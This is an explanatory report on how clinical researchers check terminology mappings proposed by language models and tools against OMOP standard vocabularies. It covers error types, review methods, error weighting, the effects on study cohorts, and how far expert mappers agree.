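# Human validation of AI-proposed terminology mappings in clinical research

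## Terminology mapping in clinical research and the ways people check it

Terminology mapping means linking a term in one set of health records to a concept in a standard vocabulary that other records share. Clinical researchers need it whenever they pool data from several hospitals or trials. One hospital may record a diagnosis as a billing code, another as an English phrase that a doctor typed, and another as a phrase in Hebrew, so a search for one of these will miss patients whose records use the others. Before the analysis can begin, someone has to match each source term (the code, label or phrase as it appears in the original data) to a standard concept. Language models now propose many of these mappings, and specialists check them.

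Terminology mapping can be a very large job. In *Kineret* (2025), Rappoport, Livne and colleagues describe converting records from six Israeli government hospitals, for which the team mapped more than 64,000 source concepts to about 33,000 standard ones. Some descriptions were in Hebrew, the diagnosis catalogue was a national extension of an American one, and each hospital could add its own codes. New codes still arrive with every periodic load. Trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. In a test described in *'Crossing borders' in data standardisation* (2026), researchers pooled data from 53 patients in three cancer trials in the Netherlands, Norway and Finland, and found standard concepts for 241 of the 306 source terms.

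### The vocabularies and OMOP

Different vocabularies cover different parts of medicine. SNOMED CT, a large clinical vocabulary whose concepts form a hierarchy from general to specific, is the usual choice for conditions. LOINC covers laboratory tests and other measurements, with separate codes, for instance, for a substance in blood and the same substance in urine. RxNorm covers drugs on the American market. Clinical trials often use WHODrug, which Lagerlund, Strese and colleagues (2020), in *WHODrug*, describe as a worldwide dictionary for coding medication in trials and spotting medication problems in safety monitoring. MedDRA covers adverse events. Australia's medicines regulator, the TGA, describes events with MedDRA's "preferred terms", each of which stands for a single medical concept under a heading such as "cardiac disorders". Hospitals commonly record diagnoses with ICD, the World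 Health Organization's classification of diseases, which countries adapt into their own versions.

The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) data model, maintained by the international research community Observational Health Data Sciences and Informatics (OHDSI), joins these vocabularies in one structure. According to Ostropolets's vocabulary chapter in OHDSI's online book, OMOP's curators aim to pick one concept from one vocabulary as the standard concept for each clinical meaning, and link equivalent codes to it through a relationship called "Maps to". Atrial fibrillation has codes in ICD-9-CM, MeSH and the Read codes of British general practice, but only the SNOMED CT concept represents the condition in OMOP data. ICD diagnosis codes therefore enter as source codes. MedDRA serves as a classification, which researchers can use to search and group conditions, but they do not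 store a patient's condition under a MedDRA concept.

### From "heart attack" to a standard concept

When a doctor writes "heart attack" in a patient's record, OMOP's table of conditions can store that fact in three fields, which HL7's *Definitions for the ConditionOccurrence logical model* describes. The first keeps the source's exact words. The second holds a concept for the source code, if there is one; for example, the Disease Ontology's *myocardial infarction* entry links the disease to I21 in the American version of ICD-10. The third holds the standard concept, which studies across a network of databases must use.

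The phrase "heart attack" should map to 22298006, "Myocardial infarction (disorder)", and SNOMED International's *Synonym* page lists it among that concept's American English synonyms. The right concept is hard to find by search because the phrase matches dozens of concepts across vocabularies, as Niknam-Shirvan, Loesch and Kennedy point out in *An Explainable, Query-Time Latent Semantic Graph View of the OMOP Vocabulary*. The mapping also depends on context. A heart attack in the patient's family is a different fact from one in the patient, and OMOP splits a family-history entry into two parts, one for the history and one for the disease.

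Mappers can also confuse codes from different systems. OMOP gives every concept its own identifier, so the SNOMED CT concept 22298006 is 4329847 in OMOP. The Disease Ontology entry lists a different SNOMED CT code, 66514008, and a mapper who copied it would need to look up what it denotes. *Employing General-Purpose and Biomedical Large Language Models with Advanced Prompt Engineering* (2026) tested language models, including GPT-4o, on the code lists for studies of drug effects. Of 364 errors, 62 were codes from the wrong coding system, nearly all because the models gave well-formed SNOMED CT or RxNorm codes where the reference answers used OMOP identifiers. A scorer who compares only the numbers cannot tell such an answer from a wrong diagnosis.

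### Usagi: a suggestion and an Approve button

The established tool for this work is Usagi, a free program from OHDSI. As OHDSI describes the process, the program matches text and a person reviews every match, preferably someone who knows both the coding system and medical terminology.

The user loads a file of source codes with English descriptions, ideally with a count of how often each code occurs. Usagi compares each description with the names and synonyms in the OMOP vocabulary and shows the best match with a score, typically between 0 and 1. OHDSI's *Importing Source Codes into Usagi* gives the example of the Dutch term "Hoesten" ("Cough" in English), for which Usagi suggests "C/O - cough" (complains of cough) with a score of 0.58. The reviewer may approve this match. Later in the guide, the reviewer instead searches for the plain concept "Cough" and uses that. The guide treats both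 choices as reasonable, so the final mapping depends on whether the reviewer searches for alternatives.

Reviewers can also attach a second concept, leave a comment, or assign concept 0, which means no match. Usagi exports only approved mappings, but users can approve mappings without inspecting each one closely. If the source file already supplies a concept for each code and users trust that information, they can select the whole group and approve it at once. The guide also suggests starting with the highest scores because this clears many codes quickly. Training slides from OHDSI (2024) add separate fields for who made the mapping, who reviewed it, which tool they used and how confident they were. These fields cover most of what an audit trail needs.

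Text matching can return concepts that share words with the source term but not its meaning. *Lettuce* (Mitchell-White, Omidvar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Now Foods omega-3", a fish-oil supplement that a participant named in a questionnaire. A text search of Athena, OHDSI's vocabulary website, returns other products from the same company, such as calcium ascorbate tablets, so the reviewer has to find the right concept. Teams still use text matching despite this. *Harmonizing patient health data into the OMOP common data model* (2026) describes the use of Usagi on tuberculosis records from a hospital in Cameroon. For the local label "TPM-", Usagi returned pulmonary tuberculosis, extrapulmonary tuberculosis and a tuberculous abscess of the lung, and the team used the clinical context to choose among them.

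### What a mapping agent does

A mapping agent interprets terms and runs the searches, which Usagi leaves to the reviewer. Ahn, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic Model Context Protocol Framework for Medical Concept Standardization*, built one at UTHealth Houston with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 as the language model. (The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect such models to outside tools.) Given "CP", the agent expands the abbreviation to "chest pain", using the clinical context and the OMOP table that the answer must fit. It then queries Athena for candidate concepts and selects one, preferring valid standard concepts from the usual vocabulary for that kind of data. It returns the concept's identifier and name with a written reason for the choice.

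*Clinical Laboratory Terminology Standardization for Semantic Interoperability* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes LabBridge, a system that maps Chinese and English laboratory tests to LOINC. LabBridge translates the Chinese names into English and looks up background information that can distinguish "Ca" (calcium) from "CA" (cancer antigen). Its language model then answers five times, and the system uses the majority answer.

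Both LabBridge and Lettuce can retrieve candidate concepts by meaning. A model turns each term into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and the program compares embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. Mitchell-White and colleagues report a cosine of 0.83 between "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen", two names for one drug, and 0.74 between "paracetamol" and "ibuprofen", two different painkillers. So embeddings are good at listing the right concept among the candidates but much worse at choosing between similar concepts, which is why the selection step matters.

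Most of the accuracy nonetheless depends on retrieval. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the accuracy of LabBridge with DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90% to 19% on the Chinese tests and to 7% on the English ones. Vocabulary size mattered almost as much. LabBridge reached 90% when choosing among 1,487 common codes, but accuracy dropped to 41% and 39% when the researchers opened the search to all 104,054 codes in LOINC. An agent's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many concepts it had to choose from. Models available in December 2026 may do better than GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3, which are all older.

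LabBridge also checks its own output. If a code has the wrong format or is missing from LOINC, the system retries up to five times and then flags the item for an expert. Structural validity requires that a code exists, is current and matches its name, but LabBridge checks only the code's format and existence. Wu and colleagues state that this check does not establish semantic correctness, which requires the concept to mean the same as the source term. They leave that judgment to experts, who verify candidates instead of looking up codes. Wu and colleagues argue that confirming a correct mapping is much faster than searching from scratch. This seems likely, but their experiments measured accuracy, not reviewers' time, and an expert can confirm an incorrect mapping just as fast.

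### Kinds of mapping error

The most basic error is an identifier that doesn't exist. Ahn and colleagues removed their agent's access to Athena and gave it 48 medication terms. The model invented an identifier in five cases, and in the other 43 it gave a real identifier that belonged to a different concept from the one it named. With access restored, all 48 answers were valid. A database query can detect both errors, so clinicians don't need to check for them.

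A wrong concept is more dangerous because the code itself is valid. LabBridge's translation step turned the Chinese for "mucus threads in urine" into "Mucilaginous proteinuria", and the system then chose the LOINC code for protein in urine. That code exists and matches its name, so only someone who compares it with the original Chinese will see that the laboratory was testing for something else.

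Some targets are too general. ICD-10-CM has a code for "Bitten by goose", but SNOMED CT has no equivalent, so OMOP maps the code to "Peck by bird". OHDSI calls this an "uphill" mapping. Ostropolets writes that the curators accept one only if the lost detail is irrelevant to standard research uses. Whether such a mapping is an error therefore depends on the study. Few studies need to know that the bird was a goose, but a reviewer who does not know what the data are for cannot always tell whether the lost detail matters.

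A target can also be too specific, adding information that is not in the source term. In *Developing a Thai User Interface Terminology*, Tangchitnob, Ponthongmak and colleagues (2026) mapped "home SBP", a systolic blood pressure taken at home, to "Average home systolic blood pressure", which adds "average". Language models often make both kinds of error. *A framework for structuring Thai medical documents* (2026) describes models that chose clinically related "neighbor" concepts that were more or less specific than the reference.

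The target may also be too general in one respect and too specific in another. Tangchitnob and colleagues mapped "over-the-counter drug use" to "Patient on self-medication". The two overlap, but a patient may take an over-the-counter drug on a doctor's advice, and may self-medicate with leftover prescription tablets.

The Thai team knowingly chose these targets as the best available. Their 2,054 terms gave 2,083 results, of which 85.5% were full matches. Another 5.9% had a broader target, 2.7% a narrower one and 3.9% an inexact one, and 2% remained unmapped. Roughly one result in eight was therefore a compromise even after experts had considered it, and a reviewer who can only mark mappings "right" or "wrong" will have to force these cases into one or the other. *Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes* (2022) gives the example of "Essential and other specified forms of tremor". The SNOMED CT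 term "Tremor" is too broad for it, and "Essential tremor" leaves out the other forms.

The labels for whether a target is broader or narrower than its source term also cause trouble, because reviewers can easily record the opposite of what they mean. Usagi's guide defines a "wider" target as one with more information than the source, whereas Tangchitnob and colleagues call a target "broader" when it encompasses the source term's meaning, and so normally carries less information. In one row of the UK Biobank paper, "Tardive dyskinesia" is the broad option and "Disorder of nervous system" is the narrow one, which looks like a simple swap.

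The last kind is a missed concept. "Hepatitis E with hepatic coma" is one ICD-9-CM code, but OMOP needs two SNOMED CT concepts to express it, so an agent that returns only the hepatitis concept omits the coma. An agent may also return no match for a term that has a good one. It should leave a term unmapped only when no good match exists. *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology* (2026) gives two examples of such terms, "oozing", which is too vague for any reliable SNOMED CT target, and the cancer drug TS-1, which RxNorm lacks because only certain countries have approved it. In the 2026 test on drug studies, 268 of the 364 errors were codes that the experts had listed and the models had missed, while only five were malformed or nonexistent. Those models had to produce whole lists of codes, which leaves more room for omissions than mapping one term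 does, but the proportions suggest that invented codes, the best-known failure of language models in this field, may be a small part of the problem.

### Forms of review

Having a person review every mapping, as in Usagi, looks like the most thorough approach, but reviewers can still miss errors. Tangchitnob and colleagues used this approach for the Thai terms. Two clinical experts reviewed the automated suggestions, with five real uses of each term from different patients' records, and settled disagreements by discussion. The extra context is worth the effort because a label alone may not show what the doctor meant. Even with context, reviewers are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it, and they have little reason to stay alert when most of the suggestions in a long list are correct.

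Large projects often send people only the uncertain mappings. In the Israeli project, a "language-based model", which Rappoport and colleagues do not name, handled about 85% of the terms. Laboratory staff, pharmacists and physicians used Usagi to help map the remaining 15% in their own fields. The team reports accuracy above 0.9 for the model's share and describes no individual review of those terms. If that means at least nine in ten mappings were right, up to one in ten may have gone into the research database wrong. The outcome depends on the review threshold, the rule that decides which proposals reach a person. LabBridge flags items that repeatedly fail the structural check, but the mapping of mucus to protein would have passed that check.

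Reviewers can check a random sample to estimate how often an agent errs. Ahn and colleagues, for example, drew 150 terms from UTHealth's OMOP database and split them between two experts, so that one person rated each term. This approach leaves errors outside the sample uncorrected, and it can miss a whole class of error. If a fault affects one mapping in 200, the chance that none turns up among 150 random terms is (1 − 1/200)^150, or about 47%. In a catalogue of 64,000 terms, the same fault would affect 320.

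Having two independent reviewers and an adjudicator can reveal doubts that a single reviewer would resolve without recording them. Wu and colleagues used this arrangement to create the reference mappings for scoring LabBridge. Two graduate students in clinical medicine chose LOINC codes separately, and a senior physician decided the disputed cases. The students had a simple percentage agreement of 63.4%. Most disputes concerned the specimen, such as serum or plasma. Wu and colleagues plausibly attribute the disputes to the ambiguity of the task rather than careless annotation, but the reference answers for more than a third of the terms still depended on the physician's judgement.

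In a blind comparison, the expert rates mappings without knowing whether a person or a machine proposed them. This guards against undue trust in the machine and undue suspicion of it. Using independent evaluators does not provide the same protection by itself. The UTHealth evaluators rated human and machine mappings for the same terms and had not made the human ones themselves, but Ahn and colleagues do not report that they hid the source of each mapping. Blinding also does not fully reflect everyday practice, where reviewers usually know that the suggestion came from an agent.

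An expert who sees only the agent's chosen concept might well notice that it refers to protein when the record has mucus, but is much less likely to notice a second concept that nobody proposed. Which errors does each form of review catch?

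## Which mapping errors change a study's results

Many imprecise mappings, such as "Peck by bird" for a goose bite, don't harm most studies. Reviewers most need to catch the errors that drop patients from a study or add people who don't have the disease.

The most direct evidence on how much mapping changes which patients a study includes predates language-model agents. In *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018) measured how moving from ICD codes to SNOMED CT changed which patients a search returned.

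### Nine diagnoses in one hospital database

The team took nine sets of ICD-9-CM codes from eMERGE, an American research network that publishes validated disease definitions. The sets covered type 1 and type 2 diabetes, appendicitis, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), cataract, Crohn's disease, rheumatoid arthritis and two versions of heart failure. The team ran each set on a New York hospital database of more than five million patients. A patient joined the cohort, the group a study counts, if any code in the set appeared anywhere in their record.

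Such a test requires translating both the patients' records and the search. Hripcsak and colleagues used OHDSI's curated maps for the records throughout and varied only the search. They built two SNOMED CT versions of each code set by hand, one to mimic the original and one to carry its authors' intent over to ICD-10-CM data as well. They also generated four versions automatically, which differed in how many of the more specific concepts below each mapped concept they included.

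The team searched the untranslated records to find the true cases, first with the original ICD-9-CM codes and then with those codes plus the ICD-10-CM codes the original authors would have wanted. The error rate was the number of patients wrongly included plus the number wrongly left out, divided by the number of true cases.

The hand-built sets had errors of at most 0.15% against the first standard, and the version designed for both vocabularies had errors of at most 0.26% against the second. The automatic sets had errors of up to almost 10% for ADHD. For rheumatoid arthritis, one automatic set had an error above 250% because it included about 25,000 patients who did not belong, along with 9,655 who did. That set included every concept below each mapped one. One of the original codes was the broad "Rheumatoid arthritis and other inflammatory polyarthropathies", so the search probably included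 many other joint diseases.

A single concept seems to explain the ADHD result. The original set included code 314.0, attention deficit disorder of childhood, but left out 314.00, the form without hyperactivity. OHDSI maps both to the same SNOMED CT concept, so no search of the mapped data can separate them. The experts excluded the concept because they reasoned that hospitals cannot claim payment for 314.0 and would seldom use it. Their set missed 19 patients, while the automatic sets, which kept the concept, wrongly included 1,362.

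All the ambiguities that affected patients came from two or more source codes merging into one concept. For example, the codes for diabetic coma in type 1 and type 2 diabetes both become "Coma associated with diabetes mellitus". This doesn't matter in a study of diabetes as a whole, but researchers studying only type 1 must either drop those patients or accept some with type 2. OHDSI had no concept yet for 57 new ICD-10-CM codes for type 1 diabetes, but this gap was harmless because the hospital had not used any of them.

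Hripcsak and colleagues conclude that mapping adds very little error, and they compare their 0.26% with an earlier estimate that 14% of diagnosis codes are wrong before any mapping. Their conclusion seems right for ICD codes and OHDSI's maps. The test is much weaker evidence about mappings that an agent has just proposed, because every search ran on records that used maps specialists had already corrected. The team also judged cohorts by billing codes rather than by whether patients had the disease, and could not rule out that the few misplaced patients were the ones who mattered most.

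*Translating and evaluating historic phenotyping algorithms using SNOMED CT* (2022) shows how much the handwork contributed. Researchers tried to replace long lists of British Read codes with one SNOMED CT concept and everything below it, and could do so for 257 of 276 diseases. Only 29 of the new cohorts were identical to the old ones. Just over half (135) scored above 0.9 on F1, a measure that falls when a search misses patients or includes the wrong ones.

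### Errors per term and errors per patient

Most tests of mapping agents measure the percentage of terms mapped correctly, but some terms appear in thousands of records and others in only a handful. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 source terms and 100,000 records. The term for type 2 diabetes accounts for 20,000 of the records, while 100 rare terms account for ten records each.

| Invented example | Error per term | Wrong records | Error per record |
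|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A maps the 100 rare terms wrongly | 10% | 1,000 | 1% |
| Agent B maps only the diabetes term wrongly | 0.1% | 20,000 | 20% |

By the usual measure agent B is a hundred times better, yet it spoils twenty times as many records. The frequency-weighted error corrects for this:

E = Σ(nᵢ × eᵢ) / Σnᵢ

Here nᵢ is the number of records that contain term i, and eᵢ is 1 if the mapping of term i is wrong and 0 if it is right. If every term were equally common, E would equal the ordinary error per term.

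A study can lose a record without losing the patient, because a patient may have several codes for the same disease. If the 20,000 diabetes records belong to 8,000 patients, and 7,000 of those patients also have another diabetes code with a correct mapping, the study loses 1,000 people. Hripcsak and colleagues suggest that this redundancy is one reason their errors were so small.

Real data can be as lopsided as the invented example. *Transforming Primary Care Data Into the Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership* describes a project that mapped only 170 of 2,312 laboratory terms (7.4%) but covered 88.1% of the laboratory records. Nadkarni and Darer (2010), in *Determining correspondences between high-frequency MedDRA concepts and SNOMED*, had already argued for starting with the terms that occur most often in real adverse-event data.

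Common laboratory tests can be harder to map than rarer ones. Wu and colleagues found this in one of the two datasets they used to test LabBridge, the LOINC agent, which they published in August 2026. The datasets held 317 Chinese test names from a hospital in Guangdong and 288 English ones from an American emergency department, all in frequent use. Accuracy ranged from 81% to 90% across five language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B). On the Chinese names, the agent was right for 85% of the most common 30% of tests and 93% of the least common 30%. Wu and colleagues explain that common tests often need fine distinctions, such as potassium in serum, plasma or whole blood, while a rarer test like hepatitis B surface antibody is hard to confuse with anything else. On the English names, DeepSeek-V3 scored 90% both on the most common tests and overall. For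 the Chinese hospital, accuracy per term therefore probably overstates the share of laboratory results that ended up under the right code.

Even a correct mapping can lose patients if SNOMED CT's hierarchy is missing a link. A search for a concept normally includes everything below it in the hierarchy, so a missing link leaves out patients coded under the disconnected concepts. In *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, Hao, Li and colleagues (2024) studied 407 missing links and 48 false ones, all confirmed by experts, in the records of about seven million Americans. The missing links significantly reduced the share of relevant patients that searches found, and the false ones significantly increased the share of irrelevant patients. The team calculated each effect twice, once with equal weight for every concept and once with all the patients pooled,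 which gives common concepts more weight, much as one might weight mapping errors by frequency. A reviewer who compares a source term with its target would not see these faults in the hierarchy.

### Grading errors by severity

Frequency weighting treats a slightly imprecise code and a completely wrong one as equally bad. Wu and colleagues propose grading errors as minor, moderate or major, and argue that a code with the wrong specimen type is riskier than one that is one level too general. Structural checks like LabBridge's cannot grade errors this way because they do not test meaning.

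Wu and colleagues graded the agent's errors as minor or major. An error was minor if the agent had the right substance and a similar specimen, such as plasma instead of whole blood. It was major if the substance was wrong or the specimen fundamentally different, such as urine instead of blood. For the three best models, major errors were below 9% on the English tests and below 12% on the Chinese ones. Wu and colleagues describe the vast majority of errors as minor, apart from the rare translation errors. The reported figures don't establish this, because these models made errors of any kind on only 10% to 13% of tests, so most of their errors could still have been major.

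The line between the grades is also debatable. Glucose readings are lower in whole blood than in plasma, so if a "minor" error maps whole-blood readings to a plasma code, a study that identifies diabetes by a plasma cut-off could miss patients.

Paoli, Lanza and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunities and challenges in automated coding of electronic health records*, used different classes for a related task, the coding of whole clinical reports for rare-disease registries. Their system combined a rule-based program with Gemini, GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet, and assigned ICD-9-CM codes to 99 synthetic reports in Italian. Experts found 500 codes that the reports called for and sorted the system's output as follows:

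| Class | Meaning | Share of 500 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The experts accepted the code | 73.6% |
| Incorrect | Wrong, with a direct clinical effect | 17.0% |
| Inaccurate | Imprecise, with a minor clinical effect | 5.2% |
| Missing | The system overlooked a clinical term | 4.2% |

The experts started from the system's codes and knew where they came from, so they may have been too lenient.

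The separate class for missing codes is an improvement on Wu and colleagues' scheme, because an omission removes patients without leaving a wrong code to find. The examples in the other classes show that an error is hard to grade without a study in mind. In one report, the system turned "motor vehicle accident" into an accident that injured the driver. In another, it turned "chronic bronchitis" into "obstructive chronic bronchitis". The experts called both inaccurate. The first error would affect hardly any medical study, but the second adds an airway obstruction that was not in the report and would put the patient into a study of obstructive lung disease.

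The system's wrong procedure codes were also very unevenly spread. It wrongly assigned two catch-all codes, one for steroid injections and one for other injections or infusions, a total of 24 times. A registry that used these data to count steroid injections would greatly overcount them, while most other counts would have much smaller errors.

Kidney research has a similar problem with targets that are too general. In *Lost in transformation* (Nestor, Krishna Murthy and colleagues, 2026), three kidney specialists rated how well standard mappings preserved the meaning of 585 ICD codes. They rated 39% of the mappings to Phecodes, broad disease groups common in genetic research, as poor. Almost all the SNOMED CT mappings were good, but the crosswalk used in the study covered only 35% of the codes. One Phecode combines IgA nephropathy with membranous nephropathy, two kidney diseases with different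 causes and treatments. That is fine for counting kidney patients, but a genetic study might miss a gene that affects only one of the two diseases. Nestor and colleagues have not yet tested whether this happens.

### From a wrong code to a wrong result

Few researchers have traced an automated error through to a study's conclusion. The clearest recent example comes from survey data, not terminology mapping. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) had small language models clean and recode data from a long-running study of young people in England. They ran the same simple regressions on the models' data and on data that researchers had prepared.

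An error count would not have predicted which mapping errors changed the regression results. Ministral 3 14B, the weakest model that produced usable output, coded some missing income values as "1" instead of "-1". Its script ran without a warning and the data looked normal, but the estimated link between being in paid work at 19 and income at 32 changed from −£38.64 to +£10.60. The same model also made a mistake in the variable for sex, but this only moved the estimated link with body mass index from −0.68 to −0.66. Data from the best model, Gemma 4 31B, gave the same results as the researchers' data in all six regressions, even though the model had prepared only 86% of the variables correctly across the whole test.

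Whether mapping errors change a study's results often depends on whether they fall evenly across the groups being compared. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026), which concerns language models that label data for research, gives the condition for a simple linear model. The estimates are unbiased only if E[e | X] = 0, where e is the labelling error in the outcome and X is the set of explanatory variables. This means that the errors must average zero in every group the study compares.

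Mapping errors can easily break this condition because each hospital has its own terms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2,000 patients take a new drug and 2,000 take an older one. Eight people on the new drug and two on the old one develop liver failure, so the new drug appears to carry four times the risk. Five of the eight were treated at one hospital, whose local term for liver failure an agent has mapped to "abnormal liver function". That leaves three recorded cases against two, and the difference between the drugs almost disappears. If the error had instead removed half the cases from each group, the counts would be four and one, and the ratio would still be four. In a database of 100,000 records, those five wrong records give a frequency-weighted error of only 0.005%. Frequency weighting is therefore a poor guide to drug safety, where the most important events are often rare.

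Local coding habits cause differences of this kind. *Addressing Data Quality Challenges in Lung Cancer Data* describes a hospital where records of upper-lobe lung cancer mapped to different OMOP concepts depending on whether they used C34.1 or C34.10, two codes with the same clinical meaning. A search for only one of the concepts would miss some patients.

Results can also change after a review is complete. Dymshyts (2024) examined 599 ready-made cohort definitions in OHDSI's library and found that vocabulary updates had affected 343 of them. Some concepts were no longer standard, and 854 source concepts had dropped out of the definitions, mostly because their mappings had changed. Dymshyts counted changes to the definitions rather than to the patients they select, so many of these may be harmless. Still, an approval applies to one version of the vocabulary, so a team that updates its vocabulary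 needs to run its cohorts again.

### A working definition

A mapping error matters to a study if correcting it would change who is counted, what is measured or which safety signal appears. To test whether it changes who is counted, a team can run its search with the old and corrected mappings and count the patients who enter or leave each group it compares. An error can also give the right patients the wrong measurement, as when LabBridge confused mucus with protein in urine. To check for a change in safety signals, the team compares the number of adverse events on each treatment before and after the correction. Almost any correction to a common term will add or remove some patients, so the team should decide beforehand how much change it can tolerate. A one percent change in a large cohort might be acceptable, but a change of even one case may be too much when counting liver failure.

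To find such errors, reviewers need to look beyond the terms that an agent mapped to the study's own concepts. In the invented drug study, a reviewer who checked every term under "liver failure" would have found no errors, because the five missing patients were under "abnormal liver function".

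## How far expert mappers agree: 749 terms, three experts and one tool

Tests of mapping agents usually treat experts' mappings as the right answers and count how often the agent matches them. But experts who map the same source term independently often choose different concepts, so a mismatch may be the agent's error, the expert's error or a reasonable difference of opinion.

*Jackalope Plus Adventures*, a 2026 poster by Kaduk, Talapova and colleagues, compares three experts with an automated mapping tool, Jackalope Plus. The experts independently mapped 749 source terms from ICD, MedDRA and other vocabularies, and the tool mapped the same terms. The team then compared the answers from each expert and the tool with a community-curated reference that follows OHDSI's standards. Each answer is a set of concepts, because one term may need several. A "match" is the same set as the reference,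 a "partial" answer shares at least one concept with it, and a "no overlap" answer shares none.

| Mapper | Time | Match | Partial | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 16 hours | 67.82% | 20.83% | 11.35% |
| Expert 2 | 7 hours | 62.62% | 11.61% | 25.77% |
| Expert 3 | 12 hours | 54.34% | 30.31% | 15.35% |
| Jackalope Plus | 16 minutes | 13.08% | 63.15% | 23.77% |

Even the expert closest to the reference differed from it on almost a third of the terms. Expert 2, the fastest, spent about 34 seconds on each term and had the most answers with no overlap, while expert 1 spent about 77 seconds and had the fewest. This could be a coincidence with only three people, but longer searches may well find better concepts.

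The table compares each expert with the reference, not with the other experts. Experts 1 and 2 must both have matched the reference on at least 30% of the terms (67.82 + 62.62 − 100 = 30.44). They could have given identical answers on at most 86% of the terms, the sum of the smaller share in each column (62.62 + 11.61 + 11.35). Kaduk and colleagues conclude that the experts varied a great deal. That is probably true, but the published figures are consistent with any level of agreement between Experts 1 and 2 from 30% to 86%.

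### Why the answers differed

Many source terms combine several ideas, and mappers split them differently. "Anxiety and depression" can become two SNOMED CT concepts or the single concept "Mixed anxiety and depressive disorder". Mappers also differ over how specific to be, so one chooses a parent concept and another a concept below it. They also sometimes choose different concepts under the same parent. Kaduk and colleagues list all of these causes of disagreement, along with differences in "modeling strategy", which probably means different conventions for representing the same kind of fact.

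Some disagreements were mistakes. *Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10*, a 2007 trial with two coders, describes cases where a coder missed the word "acute" in "acute otitis media" or did not follow the mapping rules. Other disagreements came from differences between the vocabularies. For example, SNOMED CT distinguishes between a body "system", an "organ" and a "tract", but ICD-10 has no corresponding groups.

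Kaduk and colleagues point out that an answer with no overlap isn't necessarily wrong, but the poster doesn't report any further review of these answers. Expert 2's 193 answers with no overlap could be mostly valid alternatives or mostly errors. Expert mappings can't be assumed valid, since evaluators in Ahn and colleagues' study rated about a quarter of the existing ones completely inappropriate.

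### What counts as a partial match

The Jaccard index is a common way to measure how far two sets overlap. It divides the number of concepts that both sets contain by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A match scores 1, no overlap scores 0, and partial overlap scores somewhere in between. Suppose the reference for "anxiety and depression" is the pair "Anxiety" and "Depressive disorder". Answering with only "Anxiety" scores 1/2, and answering with both concepts plus three irrelevant ones scores 2/5. Answering with only "Mixed anxiety and depressive disorder" scores 0, even though that concept covers both conditions and "Anxiety" covers just one.

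The poster doesn't report Jaccard scores or how many concepts each mapper gave per term, so the tool's 63% rate of partial agreement is hard to interpret. A tool that returned ten concepts for every term would often include a correct one, but a reviewer would then have to remove the other nine. Jackalope Plus shared at least one concept with the reference on 76% of the terms, and expert 2 did so on 74%. Expert 2 had almost five times as many exact matches as the tool, which matched the reference exactly on only 98 of the 749 terms.

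Strict scoring can also be too harsh. The comparison gave no credit for a concept just above or below the reference concept in the hierarchy, so the 13% doesn't measure how many of the tool's answers were clinically right. Measuring that would require someone to judge the other 651 answers. The team also had not tuned the tool for the task.

The tool's 16 minutes covers only a first draft, while the experts' hours produced mappings that a person had already considered. Kaduk and colleagues recommend using the tool for a first pass that experts then correct, and they call it highly effective for this, but their experiment did not test that arrangement. Testing it would have required a group of experts who started from the tool's output, with a record of how long they took and how many errors remained.

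### Who made the tool

Several of the poster's authors have a stake in the result. Jackalope Plus comes from SciForce, an IT company in Kharkiv, Ukraine, which presents Jackalope as its own work in *Transforming Complex Medical Data into Clinical Insights with Jackalope* (2024). Seven of the ten people named on the 2026 poster had listed SciForce as an affiliation two years earlier, in *Jackalope Plus Performance* (Kaduk, Khilchevskyi and colleagues, 2024). The AI-enhanced version that the developers described in *Jackalope Plus* (Kaduk, Vikhrak and colleagues, 2023) used an embedding model to narrow the vocabulary to a short list of candidates. The poster does not name the model used in the version tested.

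This connection is a reason to be careful with the more generous interpretations, such as the description of partial overlap as clinically meaningful. It gives little reason to doubt the 13%, since that figure is unfavourable to the product.

Jackalope Plus looked much better in the 2024 test. On 40 terms, it produced 31 correct mappings in 27 minutes, manual searching produced 29 in 104 minutes, and Usagi produced 21 in 35 minutes. However, the team had only three testers and assigned the methods according to their preferences, so the differences may be due to the testers as much as the tools. The two tests also seem to have measured different things. Jackalope Plus took about 40 seconds per term in 2024 and just over one second in 2026, so a person was probably choosing among its suggestions in the earlier test.

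### Professional coding services in 2007

Experts disagreed about mappings long before language models were used to produce them. In *Variation of SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts Among Coding Experts*, Andrews, Richesson and Krischer (2007) sent 319 question-and-answer pairs from the forms of 15 rare-disease studies to three companies that sold coding services. The companies had to capture the core meaning of each question in SNOMED CT and could combine concepts when one was not enough. They also stated how certain they were and how precise they thought their codes were.

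The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement and works with more than two raters. They found no significant agreement among the three companies, even under a definition of agreement they call very liberal.

Some of this disagreement might have been superficial, because SNOMED CT allows several ways to express one meaning. In the follow-up paper *Comparing Heterogeneous SNOMED CT Coding of Clinical Research Concepts*, Andrews, Patrick and colleagues (2008) compared the companies' codes in a normalized form that lets a computer recognise equivalent expressions. The data still weren't acceptably comparable, and the team called for clearer and perhaps simpler rules for using SNOMED CT.

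The much higher agreement among the 2026 experts is poor evidence that experts have improved, because the tasks in the two studies were very different. A question on a research form may combine a symptom, a time period and a relative who had the disease, whereas many ICD and MedDRA terms name a single condition. The companies were also free to build their own expressions.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

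The simplest measure of consistency is percent agreement, the number of items on which two raters gave the same answer divided by the total number of items. It has a well-known weakness. When almost all the items belong to one category, two raters will agree on most of them whatever their skill. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

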